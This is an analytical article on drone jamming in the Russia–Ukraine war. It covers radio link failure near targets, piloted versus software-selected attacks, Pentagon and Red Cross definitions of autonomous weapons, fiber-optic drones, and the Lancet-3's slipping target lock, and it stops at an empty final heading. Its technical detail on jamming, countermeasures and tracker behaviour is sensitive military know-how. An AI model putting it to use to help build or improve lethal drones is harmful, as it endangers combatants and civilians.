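# Jamming in the Russia–Ukraine War and the Move to Autonomous Weapons

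## How small attack drones are steered and how jamming stops them

Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began in February 2022, small, cheap drones have become one of the main weapons of both armies. Ukraine produced nearly 2 million drones in 2024, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington. Many of them are first-person-view (FPV) drones. The pilot, some kilometres away, wears goggles that show the view from the drone's camera and flies the drone, with its explosive charge, into a vehicle, a dugout or a person.

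Pilots steer small attack drones by radio, and each army tries to break the other's radio connections. This is called electronic warfare, the use of radio energy to disrupt, deceive or listen to an enemy's electronic systems. Drone makers on both sides have responded in part by moving some of the pilot's work into software on the drone, which can continue an attack after the connection is lost. An official whose Pentagon office rewrote the US policy on autonomous weapons argued in War on the Rocks, an online defence journal, that the war had shown AI-enabled weapons to be necessary as well as useful, because electronic warfare can disrupt remotely piloted systems.

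### Three radio signals

A small attack drone may depend on commands, video and satellite navigation. Commands to climb, tilt, turn or speed up travel from the pilot's transmitter to a receiver on the drone, and the drone's camera sends video to the pilot's goggles. Together these make up the control link. Signals from GPS and similar satellite constellations, roughly 20,000 km overhead, give the drone its position. Many FPV drones fly without satellite navigation because the pilot steers using the video. Longer-range weapons rely on it more. One example is the loitering munition, a one-way weapon that circles over an area until a target is found.

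Jamming means drowning a radio signal in noise so that the receiver cannot use it. When a jammer blocks the commands, the drone stops responding. Depending on its settings, it may then cut its motors, hold its last heading or, if it can still find its position, fly home. When a jammer blocks the video, the drone still responds to commands, but the pilot cannot see where it is going. When a jammer blocks satellite navigation, a drone with no other way to find its position drifts with the wind and misses its destination.

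Satellite navigation signals are easier to overwhelm than pilot commands or video because they arrive so faint. At the drone's antenna, the signal from a one-watt jammer a kilometre away is more than a million times stronger than a GPS satellite's. Satellite signals are also the usual target of spoofing, in which an enemy sends false signals that make a drone misjudge its position, so that it may fly steadily to the wrong place. Spoofing a pilot's commands is harder because the enemy has to imitate the pilot's transmitter, including any identifying code the receiver checks for. Flooding the command channel with noise takes less knowledge. Many FPV drones send unencrypted analogue video, which an enemy with a suitable receiver can also watch.

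### Why the link fails near the target

Radio energy spreads out as it travels, so in open space the power that reaches a receiver falls with the square of the distance. Suppose that a drone is attacking a truck with a jammer on its roof. The drone is 100 m from the truck and 10 km from its pilot. If the pilot's transmitter and the jammer have equal power, the jammer's signal at the drone is stronger by

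(10,000 / 100)² = 10,000 times.

The pilot had no such trouble earlier in the flight. Halfway to the truck the two signals were about equally strong, but a kilometre from the truck the jammer's was about 80 times as strong as the pilot's. The pilot's disadvantage grows as the drone approaches and is greatest at the moment of attack, when precise steering matters most.

This calculation assumes identical antennas, a clear path through open air for both signals, and a jammer that puts all its power on the channel the pilot is using. The last assumption greatly overstates the jammer's advantage against the many control radios that hop rapidly among channels. A jammer that cannot predict the next hop has to cover them all. If it spreads its power over 100 channels, each channel gets a hundredth of it, and the jammer's advantage falls from 10,000 to 100. Some radios can also recover commands when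 the noise is stronger than the signal, up to a limit.

These refinements delay the loss of the link but don't prevent it. If the jammer must cover 100 channels and the receiver can cope with noise ten times stronger than the signal, the link holds until the jammer's signal at the drone is 100 × 10 = 1,000 times stronger than the pilot's. That happens when the drone is about 32 times closer to the jammer than to the pilot (32 is roughly the square root of 1,000). With pilot and truck 10 km apart, the link fails about 300 m short of the truck. A drone flying at 100 km/h needs about 11 seconds to cover that distance, and a truck moving at 40 km/h travels about 120 m in that time, so a drone that only holds its heading will probably miss. The figures for channels and noise are illustrative. A more powerful jammer would break the link farther from the truck, and a more powerful transmitter for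 the pilot would let the drone get closer before losing it.

The pilot's signal also weakens when the drone descends to hit a target on the ground, because hills, trees and buildings block the straight path between them. Even over flat ground, reflections from the surface weaken a signal that travels a long way at low height. In the standard textbook approximation, the power received at long range is proportional to the square of the drone's height, so descending from 100 m to 5 m weakens the pilot's signal by a factor of (100 / 5)² = 400. The jammer's signal weakens far less because the jammer is close to the drone and has a clear path to it.

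The video is harder to jam because its receiver is with the pilot. The drone and the jammer on the truck are both about 10 km from the pilot, so the jammer gains nothing from being next to the drone. It needs more power than the drone's transmitter, or a position closer to the pilot. Even without jamming, the picture often disappears when the drone drops below the treetops. A pilot can therefore lose the command link to jamming and the picture to terrain within the same few seconds. CSIS put the success rate of attacks without autonomous navigation at only around 10 to 20 percent, partly for this reason and partly because of unskilled flying.

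### Three modes of control

Software can take over more or less of the pilot's job, and the useful dividing line is who settles which object the drone hits.

In a piloted attack, a person steers the weapon until impact, even if no soldiers are at the scene. In December 2024, near the village of Lyptsi north of Kharkiv, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. People operated the machines by hand from a distance, as CSIS pointed out, so the attack was piloted even though it was unmanned.

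In a pilot-designated attack, the pilot marks the target and software steers the drone over the last stretch, which is called terminal guidance. For example, the pilot sees a truck on the screen, places a box around it and confirms. Tracking software, called a target lock, then follows the truck by finding the patch of each new video frame that best matches the patch the pilot marked. It can do this without identifying the object as a truck.

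In a self-selecting attack, people set the area and the kind of target, and software picks the object. For example, a crew might send a drone to a stretch of road behind the front to hit trucks. Automatic target recognition software detects objects in the drone's sensor images and sorts them into classes such as "truck" or "tank", and the drone attacks an object classed as a truck. No one on the crew needs to have seen that object beforehand.

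One drone may offer all of these as settings, so the label describes the attack rather than the drone. An attack that uses recognition software is still pilot-designated if the software draws boxes around possible targets and a pilot chooses among them.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US Department of Defense policy better known as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can "select and engage targets" with no more input from an operator after someone has switched it on. The definition also covers systems that an operator can override, as long as they can proceed without the operator. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

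The same directive defines an unintended engagement as one in which US forces hit people or things that the commander or operator did not mean to attack. This includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The definition would naturally include mistakes in any of the three modes, such as when a pilot flies a drone into a farm vehicle after mistaking it for an army vehicle. It does not cover a deliberate attack on civilians, which may be a crime.

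The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the laws of war, starts from nearly the same definition of autonomous weapons as the Pentagon: weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. ICRC (2026) adds that because sensor inputs and a generalized "target profile" trigger the strike, the user "cannot determine in advance who or what will be struck." In an older statement, the ICRC wrote that the user "does not choose, or even know" the specific target. The ICRC therefore puts more weight on what the user can know beforehand than the Pentagon does, whose test concerns the operator's input.

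| Mode | Who settles which object the drone hits | Pentagon, 2023 | Red Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piloted | The pilot, up to impact | Most naturally outside the directive, which exempts munitions that an operator guides by hand | Not autonomous |
| Pilot-designated | The pilot, at the moment of marking | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous while the drone pursues the marked object; disputable after that |
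| Self-selecting | Software, within an area and a type of target that people set | Autonomous | Autonomous |

The definitions agree at both ends of the table. The middle row is contentious, though the Pentagon's text seems clear at first. It lists terminal guidance onto selected targets as a semi-autonomous function, provided the operator keeps control of the choice of target. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Refreshed Autonomous Weapons Policy Will Be Critical*, published before the 2023 revision, similarly interprets the earlier US definition of autonomous weapons as excluding a loitering munition that waits for the right moment to hit a target a person has designated.

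The verb "select" is part of the problem. Heather Roff, a researcher on autonomous weapons, asked in the Future of Life Institute's *Problem Defining Autonomous Weapons*, "Is it 'detect' or 'select'?" The 2023 directive defines target selection as the identification of a target, or of a specific group of targets, for engagement, and a tracker does something close to that many times a second. Suppose the marked truck passes behind a barn and two trucks come out on the other side. A person selected the original truck, but if the control link is down, the software will select one of the two.

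The Pentagon defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to engage only targets an operator has selected. If the weapon's lock slips to the wrong truck, the result is an unintended engagement, but the weapon still counts as semi-autonomous. This is a defensible way to sort weapons for approval before use. It is less useful to people near the wrong truck, and it makes the classification depend on how reliably the lock holds, which only testing can establish.

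The two definitions also differ on homing munitions that find their target after launch. The Pentagon treats these as semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures "maximize the probability" that the intended target is the only one in the sensor's view when the sensor switches on. On this reading, a crew that has watched a lone tank through a reconnaissance drone could send an attack drone to the spot, let it pick out the tank and call the weapon semi-autonomous. By the Red Cross's account, the same strike looks much more like an autonomous one, because a match with a target profile triggers it. If the tank leaves and a tractor arrives, the crew's knowledge is out of date and only the profile determines whether the drone strikes. The Pentagon does not count a general class of target, such as a particular model of tank, as a "specific target group." An order to hit any tank of that model on the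 road belongs to the self-selecting mode under both definitions.

Scholars also differ on which weapons count as autonomous. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) discuss "last mile targeting", for weapons that have limited autonomy or have lost their operators, as part of their treatment of autonomous weapon systems. But they distinguish it from weapons that are autonomous throughout an engagement, and they ask that debates name the particular system. This is a reasonable request because, according to *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), the predominant definition is broad enough to include mundane platforms that armies have had for decades. A weapon's place in the table shows who chose the target but very little about how often the weapon hits the wrong thing.

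Official wording is also changing. CSIS reported in March 2025 that Ukraine had no formal definition, in law or policy, of "autonomy" or "autonomous weapons system", and that Ukrainians often used the words for any unmanned platform with basic automatic functions. This may have changed since, but there is still reason to be cautious about Ukrainian announcements of "autonomous" drones, because some of the drones may only navigate by themselves. The Pentagon definitions quoted above date from January 2023, and the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days from early June to update the directive. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), thought this could signal a major change in policy, while Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an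 Overhaul*, favoured an update.

### Calling off an attack

A pilot with a working link can change course at any point up to impact. If a target truck turns out to be an ambulance, or people step out of it with their hands up, the pilot can swerve into a field. CSIS found that Ukrainian operators kept this ability with drones that had autonomous functions, because they could override the software. But the override command also travels over the control link. By the figures above, it would stop reaching the drone roughly 300 m from the target, about 11 seconds before impact.

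The Pentagon's directive requires a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the limits its commander and operator intended to either terminate the engagement or obtain further input from the operator. Jamming blocks that input, so the weapon must stop by itself, which requires some onboard signal that something has gone wrong. Engineers can program the drone to abort when the match between the tracked object and the marked one weakens, or when the drone leaves a set area. They can also add a timer that disarms the warhead, or recognition software that rejects certain classes of object. But a tracker that compares patches of image cannot detect a surrender, and a drone that aborts too readily will fail against the jammed, camouflaged and moving targets it is meant to hit.

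The Pentagon lists jamming, spoofing and decoys among the causes of failure that developers must prepare for, and requires realistic testing against an enemy's countermeasures before fielding. Armies at war need weapons more urgently and have less time to test them. For any drone that finishes an attack without its pilot, the important questions are therefore what replaces the pilot's last chance to call off the attack, and how well that replacement was tested before the drone flew with a live warhead.

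## Keeping the pilot in control: new frequencies and fiber-optic cable

If the control link holds until impact, the pilot can call off an attack up to the last moment, and the drone needs no substitute for that ability. Both armies have tried to maintain the link by moving to other frequencies, relaying the signal through a second drone, and replacing radio with a fiber-optic cable that unwinds behind the drone. The potential benefit depends on how many attacks jamming defeats, and published figures for that vary widely.

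### What jamming costs

In spring 2023 the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence research institute in London, put Ukraine's losses at about 10,000 drones a month. According to UAS Vision, a news site on unmanned aircraft, the figure came from three unnamed Ukrainian officers, and RUSI did not break it down by model. That August Yuri Shchyhol, head of Ukraine's state special communications service, said Ukraine was losing 40 to 45 reconnaissance drones a day, or about 1,300 a month. Business Insider's *Russia and Ukraine are filling the sky with drones* (2023) left open whether RUSI had overstated the losses or Ukrainian officials were playing them down. Shchyhol counted only reconnaissance drones, which may explain part of the gap. Neither figure separates drones lost to jamming from those that soldiers shot down or pilots crashed.

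*I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) gives more detailed statistics from a single FPV team. Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, volunteered with the Ukrainian team in the Donbas for six months in 2024 and 2025. He counted a sortie as a success only if the drone reached the intended target, identified it correctly, hit it and exploded.

| What happened to the sortie | Share of sorties |
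|---|---|
| Hit the intended target and exploded | 43% |
| Lost to enemy jamming | 31% |
| Hit the target, but the warhead did not explode | about 10% |
| Lost to Ukrainian jamming that came without warning | about 3% |
| Lost to interference from another drone | at least 3% |
| Everything else | about 10% |

The last row is the remainder after subtraction, assuming he counted each failed sortie once. It would include drones that flew into trees or power lines, ran out of battery, or lost their signal behind a hill.

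Jamming by the two sides together accounts for 34 percent of the sorties and about 60 percent of the failures. If an unjammable link had saved all those drones, and they had then done as well as the others, the hit rate would have risen from 43 percent to about 65 percent (43 out of 66). About a third of the sorties would still have failed for reasons other than jamming.

The record leaves out some of the effect of jamming, because the team also turned down missions it expected to fail. Counting those missions, Jajcay puts the success rate between 20 and 30 percent, which implies that the team declined 30 to 53 percent of requests. He gives weather, technical faults and electronic interference as the reasons but does not say how many missions were declined for each. But he thinks the 31 percent could have been lower if commanders had not sometimes insisted on flying where enemy jammers were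 almost certainly at work.

The 43 percent comes from one team on one part of the front, and Jajcay does not give the number of sorties. Most of them were second strikes on targets that a mortar or a bomb-dropping drone had already hit, so the rate may not apply to fresh or moving targets. Other estimates are mostly lower. CSIS's figure for attacks without autonomous navigation was 10 to 20 percent. Most recently, Small Wars Journal (2026) found that Ukrainian sources repeatedly gave 20 to 50 percent, with large differences between units and sectors, and warned that the data were fragmentary.

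Crews make up for misses by launching several drones at one target. If each drone has a 20 percent chance of success, a crew needs 11 of them for a 90 percent chance of at least one hit. If each has a 50 percent chance, the crew needs four. These figures assume that the attempts are independent, which they aren't under jamming, because a jammer that stops the first drone will probably stop the second one on the same channel.

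### Where a jammed drone ends up

A drone that loses its link still carries its explosive charge, which weighs up to 1.5 kg on common single-use models. Jajcay describes drones dropping out of the sky when Ukrainian jammers came on without warning. He also describes pilots coping with a weak signal near the ground by climbing, pointing the drone at the target and hoping that inertia will carry it there once the signal goes. No software selects or tracks a target in that last stretch. If the drone misses the entrance to a basement and hits an occupied house next door, the result can be an unintended engagement, just as it can be when a target lock slips.

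A jammed FPV drone usually comes down within seconds, close to where it lost its signal. Drones that navigate by satellite can stray much farther. Spoofing can send a long-range drone into a town or across a border with nobody steering it and no target-seeking software on board.

Hit rates reveal very little about such accidents. Jajcay's categories record why a sortie failed but not where the drone came down. He required correct identification for a hit, so any attack on the wrong object would be among the failures. Small Wars Journal adds that FPV drones crowd the low airspace and the radio spectrum, which makes it harder for units to coordinate and raises the risk of hitting their own side. Piloted drones therefore have an unknown error rate of their own, and a fair judgement of autonomous weapons has to compare them with that rate, not with zero.

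### New frequencies and relay drones

A jammer covers only the bands it was built for. A crew can escape it by fitting the drone and the pilot's transmitter with radios for another band. The link then works until the enemy brings up a jammer that covers the new band too. Switching requires matching radio parts and antennas, and drones already in storage still have the old ones.

Cheap parts also limit a crew's ability to change frequencies. Jajcay's team flew with unencrypted analogue radios that worked on a handful of frequencies, and on busy sections of the front as many as a dozen teams competed for them. A team sometimes waited half an hour for a free channel. When two drones flew on the same channel, they usually interfered with each other until one crashed, and Russian drones used the same frequencies. Ukrainian infantry also often switched on portable jammers when they heard a drone,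 without waiting to learn whose it was.

Radios that hop among channels resist jamming and also ease this crowding. These radios and digital transmission were beginning to appear on FPV drones in mid-2025, though Jajcay called both rare at the time. Better radios add to the price of a drone that the crew flies only once.

Any advantage of this kind tends to be short-lived. Army Technology, a trade publication, quoted a commentator as saying that even the most elite drones in the war can become redundant "within a few weeks" as countermeasures improve. The same article cites a count of 900 Ukrainian drone builders and 300 companies working on electronic warfare. A design that depends on a gap in the enemy's jamming may therefore be out of date before a factory has delivered it in quantity.

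A relay drone hovers between the pilot and the attack drone, receives the pilot's signal and resends it at full strength from closer to the attack drone. In the example of a pilot 10 km from a truck with a jammer, the link failed about 300 m short of the truck. If a relay with the same power as the pilot's transmitter hovers 2 km from the truck, the link fails at about 60 m, and the attack drone flies without a pilot for roughly two seconds instead of eleven. A relay high above the ground can also send the signal over a hill or building that would otherwise block it.

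But the crew has to keep a second aircraft, the relay, in the air, with its own battery and its own channel in a crowded spectrum. A spokesperson for Fenix, a Ukrainian drone unit, told the newsletter Ukraine's Arms Monitor that the unit's long-range FPV flights depended on the weather and on the skill of a second operator who handles retransmission. If the relay goes down, every drone using it loses contact with its pilot.

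### Replacing radio with glass

Fiber-optic drones replace the radio link with a thin glass fiber that unwinds from a spool on the drone as it flies. Pulses of light in the fiber carry commands to the drone and video back to the pilot, so radio jamming has no effect on the link. Armies have used the same principle in wire-guided munitions for decades, as the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) points out.

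The cable removes several of the problems in Jajcay's record. Crews no longer have to share out frequencies, and the enemy has no radio signal to detect. The radio horizon no longer limits the drones either, the Kyiv Independent notes, so the pilot keeps the picture when the drone drops below the treetops. The battery lasts longer without a radio transmitter, and a pilot can land the drone beside a road and wait several hours for a vehicle. Ukrainian crews use the clear close-range video to inspect bunkers and dugouts before they strike, according to *Украина нашла новое применение для дронов на оптоволокне*, the Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Канал's summary of Business Insider reporting. Some pilots pretend that the drone has broken down and detonate it when a soldier comes near.

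A pilot can steer a fiber-optic drone until impact, which makes it safer for bystanders than a drone coasting on inertia, as long as the pilot wants to avoid hitting them and the cable doesn't break.

Russia adopted fiber-optic drones before Ukraine did. Its large-scale adoption of them in 2024 took Ukraine by surprise, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026). RBC-Ukraine's *Russia's fiber-optic FPV drones on rise* reports that Ukrainian troops first recorded their use in combat in autumn 2024, in the Sumy region, while the Institute for the Study of War dates the drones' first effects to mid-2024.

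Fiber-optic drones mattered most in Russia's Kursk region, which Ukrainian forces entered in August 2024 and left in March 2025. The Atlantic Council, a research institute in Washington, found that a disproportionate share of the fiber-optic strikes in videos by Russian war bloggers took place there. It says the drones contributed to Ukraine losing 25 percent more vehicles than Russia. Bloggers choose which strikes to publish, so the videos are a poor guide to how often the drones hit their targets, but better evidence of where Russia concentrated them.

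### What the cable costs

Cable length is the main constraint on fiber-optic drones. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, lists recorded ranges from 5 km to 40 or 50 km and notes that a longer cable needs a bigger reel, which makes the drone heavier. Even so, Serhii Lavrentiev, a drone operator in Ukraine's Forpost brigade, said in May 2026 that Russian spools had grown from 20 or 30 km in 2025 to 50 km, Gwara Media (2026) reported from the Kharkiv region.

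Russia is also putting the cable on the Molniya, a cheap attack drone larger than an FPV quadcopter. In October 2025, the Institute for the Study of War reported that Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist known as "Flash", had warned that the change would reduce the Molniya's warhead and range. On 19 November 2026, Beskrestnov reported growing use of fiber-optic Molniyas on several parts of the front, flying at about 50 m, according to NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* (2026).

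The cable also restricts how a pilot can fly. If it snags on an obstacle, the pilot can lose control. A drone cannot easily double back or circle a target without tangling its line, so fiber-optic drones are better suited to attacking a known position than to searching for a moving target. Several operators who spoke to Jajcay resisted using them. Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with Ukraine's 413th unmanned systems regiment, told Business Insider that they are slower than radio-controlled FPVs and that the cable is not very strong. He said some soldiers carry scissors and cut every cable they see. He did not think the drones were very efficient for attack, and said Ukrainian forces were trying to get an equally stable connection with radio relays.

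There is little evidence on how often fiber-optic drones hit their targets. Army Technology says they reportedly miss as much as 80 percent of the time, but gives no source. If that is right, they fail more often than the radio-controlled drones in Jajcay's record, even though they are immune to jamming. The comparison would be unfair if crews send them mainly to places where radio drones cannot fly, or against harder targets. Still, the figure is consistent with jamming being only one reason small drones fail.

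Fiber-optic drones are also expensive. In mid-2025, one with 10 km of cable cost about twice as much as a radio-controlled drone of similar range. Since then, good fiber has gone from about $4 to nearly $30 per kilometre, according to UA.News' *Russia Has Gained an Edge Over Ukraine in Fiber-Optic Cable Procurement*, which summarises a Financial Times report. Data centres are buying the same fiber. At the new price, 30 km costs about $900, up from $120. Jajcay had put the materials for an entire radio-controlled sortie at about $500. Oleksandr Yakovenko, founder of the Ukrainian drone maker TAF Industries, said the cable for a 30 km drone cost nearly $1,000. Some manufacturers have returned to wireless control or fitted terminals for Starlink, the satellite internet service, at about $300 each.

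Russia buys its fiber centrally and in large batches from Chinese suppliers, while Ukraine relies on hundreds of separate firms and intermediaries. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year's fiber-optic drone total* (2026) reported that when fiber prices jumped, manufacturers with fixed-price contracts risked being unable to deliver. Ukraine's defence ministry acknowledged the strain and allowed the contract price to adjust.

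### How many attacks now use cable

RBC-Ukraine reported an early estimate from Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces that fiber-optic models made up 15 to 20 percent of Russian FPV drones. The share has grown since. Pavlo Palisa, a Ukrainian official, gave figures for both armies in spring 2026, which UNITED24 Media reported. In September, *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) described a much faster change within Ukraine's National Guard.

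| What the figure covers | Date | Fiber-optic share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine's daily use of strike drones, whole front | By late April 2026 | 32% | UNITED24 Media |
| Russia's daily use of strike drones, whole front | By late April 2026 | 24% | UNITED24 Media |
| Russian attack drones in one operator's combat area, Kharkiv region | May 2026 | 90% | Gwara Media |
| Drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses | September 2026 | 70%, up from about 20% | Vivdych |

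The low and high figures can all be true. Palisa's averages include quiet sectors and units that have no cable, while Lavrentiev's 90 percent is one operator's impression of his own area. Even there the change was recent. In October 2025 the Institute for the Study of War cited a Ukrainian brigade's observation that Russian forces near Kharkiv still relied largely on radio-controlled FPVs because they lacked trained operators.

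Procurement figures are roughly consistent with Palisa's figure of 32 percent for Ukraine. The army received 374,000 fiber-optic drones through state contracts in 2025, and deliveries in 2026 had already passed 92 percent of that total by April. At that pace, the army would receive more than a million in 2026, about a third of the at least three million FPV drones Ukraine plans to make that year. Both sets of figures come from the Ukrainian government, and deliveries early in the year may not be typical.

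In January 2026 Oleksandr Syrskyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, told an interviewer that his country was only "catching up" with Russia in fiber-optic drones. A few months later, Palisa's figures put Ukraine ahead in share, though he claimed only parity in quality.

### Does jamming force autonomy?

The Pentagon official who called AI-enabled weapons necessary argued that electronic warfare can disrupt remotely piloted systems. Fiber-optic drones are the best test of that argument because they are remotely piloted but jamming does not disrupt them.

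Ukraine and Russia both first worked on machine vision, the image-recognition software behind a target lock, to counter jamming. According to the Institute for the Study of War, both ran into trouble in 2024 and early 2025 and turned to mass-producing fiber-optic drones. In the summer of 2024, the head of one Ukrainian manufacturer blamed weak guidance algorithms. In May 2025, after almost two years of testing, another developer called the technology "raw". His drones had trouble homing in on moving targets, and their cameras could not recognise a target from 500 m away. As of June 2025, neither army was using AI-driven drones at scale.

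The manufacturer explained that Russian forces deployed many of their jammers along the front line rather than beside likely targets, which made it hard to keep a connection from the moment of launch. A target lock doesn't help a drone that loses its pilot before the target comes into view. Such a drone would need software that can navigate to the area and find a target there, which is much harder than tracking a truck the pilot has already selected. A fiber-optic cable avoids this problem by keeping the pilot connected throughout the flight.

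At least up to 2025, jamming did not force either army to let software choose targets. Fiber-optic cable, a cheap alternative that kept a person steering, spread faster. The case for autonomy is stronger beyond about 50 km, because no cable on record is longer than that. At today's fiber prices, an autonomy module that costs less than a spool of cable is also appealing, if its [claimed success rates](#) hold up in combat.

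Cable also doesn't reduce the number of pilots an army needs or the danger they face. Watling (2025), in *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, a RUSI study based on work with Ukrainian units, describes Russian forces systematically locating drone pilots, radars and jamming posts and striking them with artillery, glide bombs and fiber-optic FPVs. The aim is to shorten the pilots' reach by pushing them back from the front. A crew flying by cable can still be targeted this way because it has to sit at the end of the cable. An army that is short of trained pilots, or is losing them, therefore has a reason to want drones that need less of a pilot's time, even without jamming.

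Russian developers worked on fiber-optic drones and machine vision at the same time. The Institute for the Study of War judged that they probably built the fiber-optic drones to gain an advantage without waiting for the machine-vision software to mature.

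## The Lancet-3: an early target lock that failed

Russian machine vision reached the front in 2023 on the Lancet-3, a loitering munition made by ZALA Aero, a subsidiary of the Kalashnikov arms concern. Faragasso's *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts* describes a weapon with two X-shaped sets of wings. Two soldiers carry it to the launch point in a case, unfold it and launch it from a catapult. The maker gives its range as about 40 km and its top speed as 80 to 110 km/h. It carries a warhead of 1 to 3 kg, and an operator on the ground steers it using a camera in its nose.

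Russia began using the Lancet in larger numbers in late 2022. The Kyiv Independent (2023) wrote that the Lancet had gained a reputation as Russia's most effective weapon against valuable targets far behind the front, including Leopard tanks, Western howitzers and air defence launchers. But it had trouble hitting moving targets. Oryx (2022), a website that documents equipment losses from photographs and videos, noted that the Lancet was not designed for them and sometimes missed stationary targets too. A target lock promised to help with moving vehicles as well as jamming.

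### The box on the operator's screen

The Institute for the Study of War dates Russia's first use of machine vision on the Lancet to mid or late 2023. A video shows the feature in use on 18 October against what appeared to be an RM-70 rocket launcher near Toretsk, about 9 km from the front line. According to Defence Blog's *Ukraine raises concerns over AI-powered "Lancet" drone*, the operator first kept the target inside a large square frame. A green border then closed around it, the message "target acquired" appeared, and the crosshair stayed on the target until the strike.

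Russian Telegram channels credited a new model, the Izdeliye-53. In *Russian forces use new drone that autonomously identifies targets*, Ivashkiv (2023) reported that it had a system for automatically distinguishing types of target and that Russia had started using it on 21 October. Faragasso, who also cites the Institute for the Study of War, says there was no evidence of its use. Defence Blog, drawing on the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express, said the drone in the video was more likely an ordinary Lancet with new software that helped the operator aim but did not replace him.

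A Ukrainian teardown of the Lancet found a Jetson TX2, a compact computer from the American company NVIDIA that can run image-recognition software. The same computer could also run a simple tracker, so the hardware alone is not enough to tell what the software did.

### How a target lock works, and how it slips

ZALA describes better target recognition in its military software only in broad terms, without naming a software architecture or a level of autonomy (Bondar, 2026, *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*). The basic principle of a target lock is publicly known, however.

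In the simplest version, the software stores the pixels inside the operator's box. In each new video frame, it compares them with patches near the box's last position and scores how closely the patterns of light and dark match. A perfect match scores 1 and an unrelated patch scores about 0. The software moves the box to the position with the highest score, and the drone turns to centre the box in the image. This repeats many times a second.

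The stored picture soon goes out of date, because a vehicle looks ten times as wide from 50 m as it does from 500 m, and the angle changes too. The software therefore has to keep replacing the picture as the drone approaches. Each replacement copies whatever is inside the box, including a strip of road or hedge if the box is slightly off-centre. If the software replaces the picture 25 times a second and the box slips by 1 percent of its width in the same direction each time, the box will have left the vehicle entirely after four seconds. Replacing the picture less often slows the drift, but then the picture may stop resembling the vehicle, and the lock breaks.

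The lock is more likely to slip to another object at long range. With an image 640 pixels wide and a 60-degree field of view, each pixel covers about 0.9 m at 500 m. A 7 m truck is then only about 8 pixels long, and a bush or a shed could match it. At 100 m the truck is about 39 pixels long. Vibration or a sharp turn can blur those pixels, and smoke can hide the truck while the software keeps searching for the best match. If the truck turns or drives into shadow, a nearby object of similar shape may match the earlier image better than the truck does.

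One position in the frame always has the highest score, even when the target has disappeared. Engineers can set a minimum score below which the drone gives up the lock, but this helps only while the lock is slipping to another object. Once the software has stored a picture of the new object, that object matches almost perfectly and the score recovers, so a rule that aborts the attack when the match weakens is not triggered. The tracker cannot tell that it is following the wrong object because it compares objects only with the stored picture. Software that also classifies objects could flag a "tank" that has become something else, though it also makes errors.

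### From an armoured vehicle to a debris pile

The Institute for the Study of War cites reports that the Lancet-3's lock-on mode had glitches in late 2023 and early 2024. Its clearest example is footage published in late January 2024, in which a Lancet-3 locked onto an armoured vehicle, turned aside at the last minute and hit a pile of debris. Other videos showed Lancets hitting artillery and rocket launchers, but the institute found none of them attacking camouflaged targets.

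The institute does not say what caused the error. Too few pixels is an unlikely cause, because the slip came late in the attack, when the vehicle should have been large in the image. But the image changes fastest at close range. At 110 km/h, a drone closes from 60 m to 30 m in about a second, and the vehicle doubles in apparent size. The last 100 m takes just over three seconds at that speed, so the operator had little time to step in.

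In early February 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, called the claims about the Lancet's autonomy unverified. Breaking Defense's *The revolution that wasn't* quotes Stacie Pettyjohn, who wrote that assessment, as saying that both armies' use of artificial intelligence to improve accuracy was probably limited. On 14 February the journalist David Hambling went further in Forbes. He noticed that Lancet videos from the previous two weeks or so no longer showed the box or the "Target Locked" message, and concluded that Russia had released the software too early and withdrawn it. Sam Bendett of CNA, another American research institute, agreed. Alexander Kott, a former chief scientist of the US Army Research Laboratory, said the analysis looked about right but doubted that independent confirmation could exist.

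The message may also have disappeared because ZALA was replacing the software rather than abandoning it. SOFX's *Advancements in Autonomous Warfare Show Russian Kamikaze Drone Targeting with AI* reports that later Lancet footage displayed the names of vehicles where the generic lock message had been. The names suggest that the software was classifying objects, but they do not show that it chose the target.

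### What the videos can prove

The debris video is good evidence that a Lancet with an active lock could hit the wrong thing, but it doesn't show how often this happened. It is also unclear who was steering, because, as Breaking Defense points out, a viewer cannot tell whether the software is guiding the drone or only highlighting the target for a human operator. If a person was steering, he may have followed the software's target box onto the debris.

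Both armies also choose what to publish, and they mostly publish successes, although Oryx found that Russia had uploaded misses and strikes on obvious decoys too. Even an apparent success may be misleading. RUSI's *Spiking The Guns* (2024) quotes an officer who had seen his gun "destroyed" online several times, although it remained intact.

The videos provide very little evidence of how well the lock performs when the operator can neither see nor steer, which is when it matters most. Footage from the Lancet's own camera exists only if the picture reached the operator's station, so if jamming or terrain cuts the video, the recording ends before impact. A reconnaissance drone may film the explosion, but it doesn't record the operator's screen. Complete recordings therefore come from attacks in which the operator could still see, and perhaps still steer.

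### What Russia did next

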